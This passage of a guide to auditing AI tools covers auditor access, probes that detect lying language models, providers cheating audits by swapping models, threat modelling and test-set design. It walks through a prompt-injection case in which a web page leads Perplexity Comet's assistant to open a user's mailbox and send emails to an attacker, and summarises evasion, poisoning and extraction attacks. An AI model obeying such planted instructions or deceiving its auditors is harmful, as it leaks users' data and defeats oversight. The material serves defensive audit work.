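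Casper and co-authors argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. Auditors can test only a limited number of inputs, so they may miss a rare one that triggers a fault. If they find a fault, they can't tell whether it is isolated or has a cause that will produce others. Goyal and colleagues also mention an experiment in which a team with access to the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team with access only to an interface did not. But their own experiments show that whether black-box access is sufficient depends on the question an audit is trying to answer.

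### How much access, data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues simulated auditors with probes, small neural networks that they trained to carry out an audit task. They varied three resources: how much of the audited model's workings the probe received, how many queries it could use, and how large the probe was, as a measure of computing power. They ran every combination 64 times on each of three tasks:

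1. Estimate a fairness gap, meaning the difference between two groups in a model's average prediction. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers for this, with gaps of different sizes.
2. Detect manipulation, where the developer reports the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent. This task used 1,500 small classifiers.
3. Detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The lies came from an existing dataset in which the models had instructions to deceive.

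A neural network computes its output in stages called layers, and its hidden layers hold the intermediate results. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the final prediction or reply. It then received scores or word probabilities, and finally the hidden layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output.

The results for the first task are reductions in the average error of the estimated gap, where 0.01 is one percentage point. The other two use AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a manipulated or lying response a higher score than an honest one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

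| Task | More access | More queries | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | Error falls by 0.01–0.03 | Error falls by 0.04–0.10, if the probe is fairly large | Error falls by 0.02–0.10 |
| Manipulation | AUROC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
| Lies | First hidden layer adds 0.13, each further one 0.01 or less | Going from 100 to 3,000 replies adds 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 |

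The fairness result arises because a gap between groups is a difference between averages of the model's outputs. An auditor can measure it from outputs alone, and the main limit is how many of them the auditor has. An auditor measuring such a gap should therefore negotiate for more queries before asking for weights.

For detecting lies, more data could make up for only part of the missing access to hidden layers. Probes given 3,000 replies but no hidden layers scored 0.90, slightly less than the 0.92 scored by probes given 100 replies and one hidden layer. Probes given both 3,000 replies and the layer scored 0.98. A developer who refuses to hand over a whole model could therefore offer a single layer, and the audit would lose little of the benefit of full access.

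That trade-off looks worse for unfamiliar kinds of lies. With full access and the most data, the probes' average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on to 0.67 on other kinds. For one kind, in which a model changes its answer under pressure, probes for two of the models did no better than guessing, and more access sometimes made results worse. The researchers suspect that the probes had learned peculiarities of their training examples.

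The first two tasks used tiny classifiers with five input features each, so their figures are a poor guide to a commercial product. The plots also show the best of 64 runs as measured on the test data, so an auditor with one attempt should expect worse results. A better method might achieve more with the same resources, though. The study's most useful result is the general one that which resource an auditor should press for depends on the question being investigated.

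### Objections about secrecy and security

Developers worry, with some reason, that access will expose trade secrets and personal data. Goyal and colleagues cite work showing that people with only API access can infer characteristics of a model, extract training data, or use its answers to train a competing model. Embedded evaluators could also take what they learn to a rival. Reuters reports that measures under discussion include having company staff watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once.

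Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers under controlled terms. For AI audits, they suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Auditors of a small tool can similarly send their test code to the vendor, who runs it on the weights while an auditor watches, so that no copy of the weights leaves the building.

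These measures are better at preventing theft than at settling what auditors can publish. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the AI companies told Reuters that the information companies regard as intellectual property can overlap with the information outsiders need to judge a risk. If a training method causes a fault, the auditors may be unable to explain the fault without describing the method. They can still publish the consequence and state that they had to leave out the cause.

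### Assurance levels

Two audits can reach the same conclusion after very different amounts of checking. To show this difference, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), designed for the companies that build the most capable models.

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, and they recommend it as the baseline. Auditors at this end of the scale rely heavily on information from the company, and their claims mostly concern a particular system.
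- AAL-2 is the near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors see more non-public information, take less on the company's word and assess risks across the company, so they can make claims about its practices too.
- AAL-3 would leave still fewer assumptions unchecked. It is not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.
- AAL-4, also not yet feasible, would let auditors rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter.

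The newsroom's vendor claims to delete uploads within 24 hours. An auditor who relies heavily on the vendor's word might report that the vendor described its deletion process and that test clips disappeared from the interface. With more access, the auditor could report that the storage held no clip older than a day. Ruling out a hidden copy would be far harder, and that difficulty shows why audits cannot yet reach the top of the scale.

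Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments and would benefit from more demand for them. The idea is still sound, and auditors of smaller tools can use it without the numbers by stating which facts they checked and which they took from the developer. A single level can mislead, because an audit may examine the model thoroughly but accept everything the company says about its staff.

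### Passing the test without improving the tool

A provider that recognises an auditor's questions can answer them differently from everyone else's. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters investigation of Meta's public library of advertisements. Meta monitored the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam adverts, ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found. The regulators then saw fewer scam adverts, and Meta avoided the cost of checking all its advertisers.

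The provider can also connect the auditor to a different model from the one customers use. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the 2015 Volkswagen scandal, in which software made cars behave differently during emissions tests. This can also happen unintentionally, for instance if the auditor's account runs on a newer release than the customers' accounts.

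A provider may need to alter very few answers to pass a fairness audit. Suppose an auditor measures the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions and fails any model whose gap exceeds a tolerance ε. Godinot and colleagues show that a provider with a true gap d has to change at least (|d| − ε) × n_min answers to pass, where n_min is the size of the smaller group in the test. With 400 test cases split evenly, a provider whose gap exceeds the tolerance by one percentage point has to change at least 0.01 × 200 = 2 answers.

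Auditors can plant canaries, test cases for which they already know the answer that ordinary users get. If the provider changes m of n answers, and each of k canaries has a probability q of going unrecognised, the chance of catching at least one change is

1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k.

In the newsroom's test, the detector flagged 31 of 400 genuine clips, and the limit was 20. To pass, a dishonest vendor would have to change 11 answers. If the auditors had already run 50 of the clips through an ordinary customer account, and the vendor couldn't recognise them, comparing the two sets of answers would have about a 75% chance of exposing the changes. This check costs little and works with black-box access, though the auditors should get permission to use the second account without revealing when or how they will use it.

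### Hiding the test cases

Godinot and colleagues go further with a protocol called R²esPIR, which hides the auditor's choice of test cases from the provider. It works like this:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate cases that represents the people or inputs the model deals with.
2. The provider runs its model on all of them and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a digest, a cryptographic fingerprint of the table that makes later changes detectable.
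3. The auditor secretly picks a random sample of the candidates and includes some canaries.
4. The auditor requests the sampled answers through private information retrieval. Each request is an encrypted pointer to a place in the table. The provider combines it with the whole table and returns an encrypted result, without learning which place the auditor wanted.
5. The auditor decrypts the answers, checks them against the digest, compares the canaries with their known answers and calculates the gap.

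The provider no longer knows which answers the audit will count, so it has to spread its changes over the whole candidate set. It also has to bring the gap below the tolerance in case the sample is unlucky. In a test on credit-card data, the auditor sampled 6,750 of 13,500 candidates, and the model had a gap of 2.8 percentage points between men and women. Hiding half of that gap took 38 changes in an ordinary audit and 152 under the protocol. With 50 canaries, the chance of detection rose from 20% to 36%.

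The protocol roughly doubled the chance of detection in most of seven such settings. With 50 canaries, the chance reached 90% in the best case, for racial gaps in data on criminal defendants. It rose only from 1.5% to 2.8% in the worst case, a hate-speech dataset whose smallest group made up 8% of the candidates. Cheating is easy when a group is small, because changing a few answers shifts the group's average a lot.

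These figures are for a cautious provider. In all seven settings, the number of changes under the protocol matches the number needed to remove the gap from the candidate set. A provider willing to risk failing could reduce the gap only to the tolerance and would pass about half the time. In the credit-card example, this takes about 76 changes. That is the same share of 13,500 as 38 is of 6,750, so canaries would be no more likely to detect the changes than in an ordinary audit.

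The protocol also assumes that a regulator can impose it, that the candidates are representative, and that the provider does not recognise most of the canaries. The canaries' answers should come from the public service. Godinot and colleagues also allow people to label the canaries by hand, but then a mismatch could be an ordinary model error.

The cryptography itself takes little time. A retrieval took about a millisecond from a 128 KiB table, which can hold a million yes-or-no answers, and 3.6 seconds from an 8 GiB table. These times don't include preparing the table, and the provider still has to run its model on every candidate.

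Zero-knowledge proofs address the swapped model more directly. The provider first commits to an approved model by publishing a fingerprint of its weights. With each answer, it supplies a proof that this model produced the answer from the given input, and the auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights. The proof doesn't show whether the model is any good, and customers get no assurance unless their answers carry proofs too. Scaramuzza and colleagues consider full proofs most suitable for audits on demand. For a constant stream of requests, proving only a random sample of the answers takes less computation.

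### Should developers pay their auditors?

The best-known proposal for making paid audits trustworthy is to license the auditors. Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom has argued for it, and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a similar scheme in 2023. Government would set the safety outcomes it wants and license independent verification organisations to check whether developers achieve them. Developers who opt in would get partial protection from liability. A verifier that fails to secure the outcomes could lose its licence.

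Supporters of private auditing hope that competition between verifiers will improve the science of testing, and that elected governments can decide how much risk is acceptable without running the tests. Brundage and colleagues, who also favour private auditing, add that governments may lack the technical skill and speed to do everything themselves.

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl thinks the incentives would ruin the scheme. He compares the verifiers to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate bundles of loans, and if one agency refused the top rating, a bank could go to another. The agencies had government approval too. But a strict agency lost customers at once, while penalties for leniency came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival.

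Scholl doubts that customers would desert lax verifiers of AI systems the way clients deserted Arthur Andersen, the accountants of the energy company Enron. People who buy a building want strict fire codes because they could lose the building, but a company that buys an AI system may prefer light checks if most of the harm would fall on others.

His comparison fits best when the developer hires the auditor, can easily switch to another, and passes the risk to someone else. It fits less well when the buyer commissions the audit. The newsroom would suffer from a bad detector, so it has a reason to want an honest report, unless an editor's reputation already depends on the purchase.

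Assigning auditors at random would stop developers from shopping around. Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that supporters count on to drive innovation. The trade-off seems worthwhile if competition mostly rewards leniency, and auditors could still compete to qualify for the pool. Alternatively, companies and governments could pay into a common fund to hire evaluators. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists proposes this, and Anthropic has endorsed it, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

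California has started to build a licensing system. SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, sets up a voluntary framework for independent verification organisations from 1 January 2027, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that Newsom then ordered officials to publish the application criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027 and to complete key work on the register by 1 December.

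On 18 November, Newsom released recommendations from a panel of four experts, including Hadfield. The panel recommends compulsory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). It also recommends letting the state revoke the licences of auditors who lack independence or skill, and suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies itself, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. State assignment would address much of Scholl's objection, but it requires new legislation.

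Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy a law. He said this makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes.

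## Building the threat model

Even with a clear scope and good access, auditors can think of far more tests than they have time to run. They choose among them using a threat model, which is a list of what could go wrong and how. The list has to cover accidents as well as attacks.

### The procedure

1. List the data types. Write down every kind of file, message and setting that enters or leaves the tool, including those that only developers handle.
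2. Draw the data flow, with an arrow from each source to every place that stores or uses the data.
3. Mark the trust zones. A trust zone is a part of a system inside which all data and processes get the same level of trust. Data that crosses its border needs checking.
4. List the connections between zones. For each, note what crosses, and how the receiving side authenticates it, meaning how it confirms where the data came from.
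5. Name the actors: people who could attack the tool, whom an attacker could use, or who could cause or suffer harm by accident.
6. Write scenarios. Each one names an actor or a cause, an event, a component and a harm.
7. Rank the scenarios by how bad the harm would be and how likely it is.
8. Let the ranking choose the tests. Every scenario near the top needs a test, and the report should list the scenarios that nobody tested.

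The first four steps only describe the tool. Auditors who skip them and start with attackers tend to list attacks they have read about, even if those attacks couldn't reach any part of the tool.

### YOLOv7, from file types to scenarios

For its YOLOv7 review, Trail of Bits drew on Mozilla's Rapid Risk Assessment and on guidance on data-centric threat modelling from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to its post on the review. The consultants began by reading the academic papers, the code and the user documentation.

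Crighton and colleagues began by listing the types of data that YOLOv7, an object detector, takes in and produces. The inputs include images, videos and live streams, as well as configuration files, files of starting weights, zip archives, text files and scripts. The outputs include four formats for exporting a trained model. A threat model that covered only pictures would have missed most of the inputs. Several of the worst flaws that the reviewers later found involve other kinds of files.

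The data-flow diagram shows a typical case. A user trains a model on a dataset from the Internet, then moves it to an inference server, the machine that runs the finished model. The server receives new images from the public Internet.

The main trust zones are the Internet, the network that holds the model, and the YOLO system, meaning the scripts and configuration files that train and test the model. Crighton and colleagues list eight connections within and between these zones. Images scraped from websites into a shared dataset arrive without authentication, as do the third-party software packages YOLO needs. Only file permissions protect configuration files stored on the network, so anyone who can write to the right folder can change them.

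The auditors then named six actors. The last column below counts the scenarios in which each one appears.

| Actor | Position | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Data upstream | The sources of images and videos | 5 |
| Local attacker | Has access to the machine that runs the model | 4 |
| Dependency upstream | The sources of third-party software packages | 3 |
| Network insider | Has access to at least one machine on the model's network | 2 |
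| Malicious contributor | Controls some or all of YOLO's source code | 2 |
| End user | Can send live data to a deployed model | 0 |

The scenarios fall into three groups:

- Dataset compromise has six. In one, the web address of a site that supplies training images expires and an attacker registers it. Anyone who then assembles the dataset downloads the attacker's images along with the real ones.
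- Host compromise, meaning control of the machine, has three. In one, an attacker who already has a foothold there plants settings that the machine-learning software loads when it starts.
- Process compromise, meaning interference with YOLO itself, has four. In one, an attacker takes over a program that monitors training and uses it to corrupt the model's weights.

That makes 13 scenarios, although Trail of Bits' post gives the total as 12. The firm may have counted two of the dataset scenarios as one, because both include an attacker who intercepts a download.

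The table of scenarios has no scores for harm or likelihood, so readers can't see how the auditors ranked them, but they can see how the scenarios guided the code review. In one scenario, an attacker with local access puts executable code into a configuration file. The code reviewers therefore manually reviewed the function that processes configuration files and found that it would run such code. They also prioritized the functions that download datasets. The threat model was useful to the two reviewers partly because it was written down, since they had not built it themselves.

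The lack of scenarios for end users is a gap. For example, no scenario covers a person who puts stickers on a road sign so that a camera running YOLOv7 misreads it. The eight connections also don't include the one between a client and the inference server, although the data-flow diagram covers that stage. This second omission did little damage because the code reviewers still checked how the server handles outside input, but a team that followed the scenarios strictly would have skipped that check.

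### Comet's two trust zones

YOLOv7 returns labels for the objects in an image and leaves other software to decide what to do with them, whereas the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser takes actions itself. In its post on Comet, Trail of Bits divides the browser into two primary trust zones. The user's machine holds browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers host the chat and the assistant's sessions. The assistant can call tools (functions) that fetch the content of a web address, control the browser and search the browsing history. These tools carry data between the two zones.

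Suppose a user asks for a summary of a page that an attacker has written:

1. The assistant fetches the page, and its text reaches the language model together with the user's request.
2. The text includes an instruction to open the user's email before summarising.
3. The model treats the instruction as legitimate and calls the function that controls the browser.
4. The browser opens the mailbox. It needs no password, because a cookie keeps the user logged in.
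5. The assistant reads the emails and sends them to a web address that the attacker chose.

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. Trail of Bits' testers later used much the same method to extract emails from Gmail.

Authentication would not stop this attack, because the browser is the user's, the servers are Perplexity's, and the person logged in to the mailbox is its owner. For an agent, the list of connections therefore also needs to record whose text can cause data to move. In Comet, that included the author of any page that the user asked the assistant to summarise. Trail of Bits recommends that developers treat user input, the system's own instructions and outside content as separate levels of trust, with different checks for each.

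Auditors who copy this model should draw the open web as a third zone, since the hostile text comes from there. They should also ask whether the assistant needs each function it can call. An assistant that can't send data to arbitrary addresses is much less useful to a thief, even if it still follows hostile instructions.

### What attackers want, know and can do

Auditors can start from known attacks on models. NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts these attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

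The taxonomy lists three attacker goals for predictive models, such as classifiers: stopping others from using the system (an availability breakdown), making it produce wrong results (an integrity violation), and learning something confidential about the model or its training data (a privacy compromise). For generative models, which produce text or images, it adds misuse, where an attacker gets around the developer's safeguards.

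The taxonomy lists six capabilities: control of the model, the source code, the inputs at the time of use, and some of the training data; the ability to send queries; and a "label limit". The last is a restriction, since it describes an attacker who can add training examples but can't choose their labels, for instance because antivirus software assigns them.

Four kinds of attack show how goals and capabilities combine. The extraction and membership examples are invented.

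| Attack | Goal | What the attacker needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Integrity | Control of an input | Stickers on a road sign make a classifier misread it. |
| Poisoning | Availability or integrity | Control of some training data | Spam full of words from ordinary emails enters a filter's training data, and the filter starts to block genuine mail. |
| Model extraction | Privacy | Queries | A rival sends thousands of clips to a deepfake detector and trains a copy on its answers. |
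| Membership inference | Privacy | Queries | An insurer works out from a model's answers whether a patient's record was in its training data. |

An attacker can use one attack to prepare another. Researchers trained a shadow model, a stand-in for the model behind Proofpoint's email protection, and used what they learned from it to evade the real system.

Attackers' knowledge, like auditors' access, ranges from black-box to white-box. A gray-box attacker is in between and might know the model's architecture but not its weights. The auditors' access doesn't have to match the attacker's. For example, an auditor with the weights can use them to find a weakness quickly, then check whether someone with only an ordinary account could exploit it.

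A threat model copied from Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy would be incomplete. The taxonomy excludes conventional attacks on computer systems, which other taxonomies cover, and many of the YOLOv7 scenarios therefore fall partly or wholly outside it. It also excludes inaccuracy and other flaws that do harm without an adversary, which account for most of the failures that IQT Labs and BNH.AI collected.

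### Harm without an attacker

In one study, a model for detecting hip fractures in X-rays did slightly better than doctors. It found 95.5% of fractures, against 94.5% for the best radiologist, and correctly cleared 99.5% of X-rays without a fracture, against 97% for the doctors. But it missed an extremely obvious fracture and made a cluster of errors on abnormal bones, such as those of patients with Paget's disease, according to the University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* (2022). Lauren Oakden-Rayner, who worked on the study, said only an audit had detected these problems.

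*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) also discusses this example and distinguishes an error from a failure mode. An error can happen once, while a failure mode is a tendency to malfunction under certain conditions, such as the presence of Paget's disease, so the errors will recur whenever those conditions do.

To find failure modes before patients do, Liu and colleagues use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method from engineering. It asks at each step of a process how the step could fail, why, and what would follow. Applied to a medical model, it works like this:

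1. Map the AI system. Auditors trace the data from its source to the model, list what the model needs in order to work properly, and search the literature for failures of similar systems.
2. Map the task around it. They work out which patients and unusual inputs will turn up, what happens before the model runs, who acts on its output, and which safeguards would catch a mistake. In the hip-fracture case, a detected fracture leads to admission under an orthopaedic team, so a missed one could send a patient home.
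3. List the ways in which each step could fail, with causes and effects.
4. Score each failure and rank the list.

Experience with human mistakes is a poor guide to step 3. Liu and colleagues report that 60–70% of human errors in medical imaging are failures of perception, for example when a reader finds one abnormality and stops looking. A model doesn't stop looking, but it can learn to rely on something irrelevant. For example, a system for diagnosing skin cancer might learn to detect the marks surgeons draw on the skin. Auditors can use a description of the training data to decide where to look, because failures are likely in groups with few examples.

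The score in step 4 is the risk priority number. Auditors usually obtain it by multiplying three ratings: severity, occurrence (how often the failure happens) and detection, where a high rating means that people would probably not notice the failure in time. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* gives a worked table, from which these rows come:

| Cause of failure | Occurrence | Severity | Detection | Risk priority number |
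|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Improper input to the model | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Human error in interpreting the results | 3 | 10 | 4 | 120 |
| Faulty model output that misleads the person reading it | 6 | 10 | 2 | 120 |
| Model that is not robust | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |

The fragile model ranks highest mostly because its failures are hard to notice. The two rows that score 120 show a weakness of the method. One failure is rated twice as high for frequency and the other twice as high for difficulty of detection, and there is no good reason to think these differences cancel out. The ratings are positions on a scale, so a severity of 10 doesn't mean twice the harm of a 5.

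Liu and colleagues intend the number to show what needs attention first and to give later audits a baseline. They write that the ratings are subjective and the number does not measure safety, so nobody should set a threshold below which a risk counts as acceptable. They also warn that FMEA has had problems with reproducibility and completeness in hospitals. Auditors can make the ratings more reproducible by writing down what each one means. In the hip-fracture audit, a severity of 4 meant possible injury or death, and 1 meant no harm to the patient. An occurrence of 4 meant several times a day, and 1 meant at most once in six months. The auditors dropped the detection rating because most failures would have been hard to notice in the existing workflow, so nearly all the ratings would have been the same.

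### The ethical matrix for FakeFinder

FMEA starts from the steps of a process, so auditors can easily overlook people who take no part in it, such as someone who appears in a video but never uses the deepfake detector that analyzes it. IQT Labs used an ethical matrix to include such people. Cathy O'Neil and Hanna Gunn had described the method as a structured thought exercise that helps people without training in ethics consider how a tool affects others.

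The matrix has a row for each group of stakeholders and a column for each of three values: autonomy, well-being and justice. Brennen and Ashley began with six groups:

- the team that built FakeFinder;
- the people who built the detector models;
- future users, meaning intelligence analysts;
- people in the training videos;
- people in the videos that users upload;
- Facebook, which owned the training data.

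The auditors interviewed FakeFinder's developers, then considered how the tool could affect each group with regard to each value. They tagged issues that needed more thought in yellow and the main concerns in red.

The cell for justice and people in uploaded videos, for example, covers the concern that the detector might make more mistakes about some groups than others, such as by race or gender. This was one of two main risks the auditors drew from the exercise, and it led IQT Labs to test the Selimsef and NTech detectors for bias. The other was that users can't tell which criteria FakeFinder applies when it labels a video as fake, so Brennen and Ashley recommended making the criteria clearer on the screen.

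The auditors then showed the matrix to a lawyer, a disinformation specialist, an AI policy specialist and a media ethicist, none of whom were connected with FakeFinder, and asked what was missing. Their second version concentrated on false positives and false negatives and added two groups, people who watch media and people who produce videos. Video producers matter because, as Brennen and Ashley point out, people make deepfakes for many reasons, some of them harmless. If a platform removes a satirist's video as a fake, it harms the satirist even though the detector was right.

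The matrix can also include benefits. Human analysts can't check every available video by hand, so deciding not to use FakeFinder also carries risks. But the exercise doesn't explain how to weigh a benefit to analysts against an injustice to the people they watch. The results also depend heavily on who fills in the matrix, as the two late additions show.

A concern listed under justice may also be a concern about performance. NDU Press (2025), the publisher of the US National Defense University, makes this point about AI in intelligence work. A model that does much worse on certain groups of people is unreliable, and analysts who don't know about the weakness may draw wrong conclusions, whether or not anyone suffers discrimination.

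### Five rows for the newsroom

A threat model for the newsroom's detector from the earlier example could have five rows. Severity is rated from 1 (an editor loses a few minutes) to 4 (a false story runs, or a source is in danger). Occurrence is rated from 1 (less than once a year) to 4 (every week). The example leaves out the detection rating to keep the arithmetic short, and all the ratings are invented.

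| What could go wrong | Cause | Part of the tool | Severity × occurrence | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An editor on deadline takes a low score as proof that a clip is genuine, and a fake runs. | Accident | Results screen | 4 × 3 = 12 | Ask ten editors what scores of 0.3 and 0.7 mean and what they would do next. |
| The detector flags genuine clips of dark-skinned people more often, so stories about them run late. | Accident | Detector model | 3 × 3 = 9 | Compare false positive rates on genuine clips of dark-skinned and light-skinned people. |
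| Compression by a messaging app makes genuine clips look altered, and second checks pile up. | Accident | Upload page and detector model | 2 × 4 = 8 | Run 400 compressed genuine clips at a threshold of 0.7 and count the flags. |
| Someone crops and blurs a fake until the detector passes it, then sends it in. | Attack | Detector model | 4 × 2 = 8 | Crop and blur fakes that the detector catches, and count how many it then passes. |
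| A stranger opens a clip that a source sent in confidence. | Attack | Stored clips | 4 × 1 = 4 | Try to open an editor's clip from another account and without logging in. |

A threat near the bottom of this list may still be worth testing, so auditors shouldn't just work down it until their time runs out. The stranger comes last because the newsroom thinks such a break-in unlikely, but the test takes only an hour or two and the harm could be grave. Liu and colleagues advise auditors to define in advance any outcomes so severe that they should never occur, as hospitals do for operations on the wrong limb. If the newsroom puts the exposure of a source in that category, auditors run the test whatever the score.

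Two of the rows also go beyond the scope the newsroom agreed to. The scope's four questions don't compare groups of people, and it excludes fakes designed to fool the detector. The auditors should raise both rows with the newsroom before testing starts. They could propose a fifth question on skin tone, and narrow the exclusion to attacks that require knowledge of how the detector works, since anyone with a phone can crop and blur a clip. If the extra tests don't fit in the four weeks, the newsroom has to decide which other question to cut.

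### How threat models fail

Some threat models list only threats that would fit any tool, such as "data poisoning" and "adversarial attack". These categories are too broad to test. A scenario that names the website whose domain could expire, and the script that would download its images, gives an auditor something to check. A threat model is probably too generic if every row would still make sense with another tool's name in it.

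A threat model can also describe software in detail without specifying how it will be used. Trail of Bits states that its diagram and scenarios for YOLOv7 don't target a particular application or deployment. This made the scenarios relevant to many developers but, as with RoBERTa, left open how much an error would matter. This may also explain why there are no scenarios for end users, since it is hard to guess what they would want from a system with no stated purpose. A company that builds YOLOv7 into a product can reuse the 13 scenarios, but it has to add its own users, accidents and harms.

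Other threat models assume attackers more capable than any the tool will meet. Much of the research on evasion assumes a white-box attacker who calculates the smallest change that will flip a result. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, fake websites that steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring, rather than optimisation. The identity-checking service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or held up pictures and videos of others, though some used deepfakes.

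The phishing evidence is weaker than it looks, however, because pages that fooled the detector completely would not have been among the uncertain samples. The researchers may have seen mainly the clumsy attacks. White-box tests are also worth running where attackers can get the weights, as they can with YOLOv7. Attackers without the weights can often succeed by crafting an input against a substitute model and using it on the real one. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

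Each scenario should state the attacker's knowledge and budget. If the newsroom's vendor allows 50 clips a day per account, 1,000 queries would take one account 20 days. A prankster would probably give up, but a government trying to influence an election might not. Auditors can then start with the attacks that need few resources and report a success with white-box access as a worst case, separately from what an ordinary sender could do.

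Threat models also go out of date. If Perplexity gave Comet's assistant a function for making payments, every web page the assistant reads could become a route to the user's money, and the old list of connections wouldn't include it. Likelihood estimates go out of date too, and many start as little more than guesses. *State of the AI* describes a radiology team that monitors its algorithms in clinical use and checks the results against the probabilities in its risk and hazard analysis. An outside auditor has usually left by the time such results come in, so the client needs a copy of the threat model that its own staff can correct.

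## Choosing the test inputs

Auditors need test inputs that would expose the failures identified in the threat model. A deepfake detector can look excellent on one collection of videos and do no better than guessing on another, so the choice of inputs can decide the result of an audit.

### Five sources of inputs

Most audits need inputs from several sources. The examples below are for the newsroom's detector.

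| Source | What it can show | What it can't show | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of real use | How often the tool is wrong in ordinary work | Much about rare cases | 400 genuine clips, drawn at random from those readers sent |
| Chosen slices | Whether the tool does worse on one kind of input | The overall error rate | 130 fakes with altered lip movements |
| Altered copies of one input | Whether a particular change affects the result | Whether the first result was right | A clip before and after a messaging app compresses it |
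| Rare and hard cases | Failures that a random sample would probably miss | How often they happen | Night footage of a speaker with a scarred face |
| Inputs built to cause failure | Whether someone can make the tool fail, and with how much effort | Whether anyone will try | A fake that the auditors crop and blur until it passes |

The newsroom can draw genuine clips at random, as long as someone has confirmed they are genuine. It can't do the same for fakes, because it receives few and may never have noticed the ones that got through. The auditors will have to get fakes from fact-checkers or make their own.

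If the genuine clips have been through a messaging app and the fakes come straight from the software that made them, a detector could score well just by recognising compression. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) reports that later analysis found a similar problem in GenImage, a large set of AI-generated images, where compression and resolution gave detectors a shortcut. The auditors should therefore send every clip through the same app.

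Auditors can choose slices from the threat model and from gaps in the training data, but someone has to label them. For the bias tests on FakeFinder, the team sorted a small set of videos by hand according to the race and gender they perceived. Brennen and Ashley acknowledge that the people in the videos might describe themselves differently. Each fake combined one person's face with another's body, and nobody knew whether the face or the body mattered. The auditors tested the Selimsef detector by face and by body, got similar results, and used only the faces for NTech.

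Those videos came from a preview version of the competition's data, which included only 66 people, according to *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020). Some slices must therefore have contained very few people, and the auditors suspected that they had too few South Asian examples. The labels may also suit one country better than another. NDU Press warns that US ethnic and racial categories can hide important differences within foreign populations.

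To estimate an overall error rate from the results for each slice, auditors have to weight each slice by how common it is in actual use. Suppose a detector misses 10% of face swaps, 20% of fakes with altered lips and 60% of fully generated people. In a test with equal numbers of each, it misses 30% of the fakes. If 70% of the fakes that reach the newsroom are face swaps, 20% have altered lips and 10% are fully generated, it will miss 17% of the fakes there.

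Professional media verifiers are a good source of hard cases. *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025) describes a suspected fake of the Philippine president whose picture quality was too poor for detection tools. In two other cases, loud music obscured the evidence in a recording supposedly of the president of Georgia, and overlapping voices did the same in a supposed phone call with an Indian politician. A test set of clean recordings with one speaker would contain none of these difficulties.

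### Rare cases in hip X-rays

The hip-fracture audit that Oakden-Rayner and co-authors published in 2022 shows why a random sample isn't enough. The model did slightly better than doctors overall but performed poorly on abnormal bones, such as those of patients with Paget's disease.

Suppose one X-ray in 500 shows a rare bone disease, and the model misreads half of those X-rays. A random sample of 1,000 X-rays would contain about two, and the model would get one of them wrong. That error would lower its overall accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, and nobody would notice a pattern. To find the pattern, auditors have to search the hospital's records for perhaps 50 patients with the disease and test the model on them separately.

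A set of cases meant to be hard for the model should include some that look easy to people. Auditors who collect only cases that people find difficult would never discover a failure like the model missing the obvious fracture.

Oakden-Rayner and co-authors also tested the model on X-rays from another hospital. It still distinguished fractures from healthy hips very well, but the threshold chosen beforehand gave a substantially different balance of errors. A hospital that relied on the original error rates could have been misled, even if none of its patients were unusual.

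### Why the developer's test set isn't enough

Developers' test sets often overlap with the training data, and a model can do well on an example it has memorized from training. BNH.AI ran the Selimsef model on both training and test videos, and the model was much less accurate on the test videos. Brennen and Ashley took this as a possible sign of overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training examples. If training clips had leaked into the test videos, the drop would have looked smaller.

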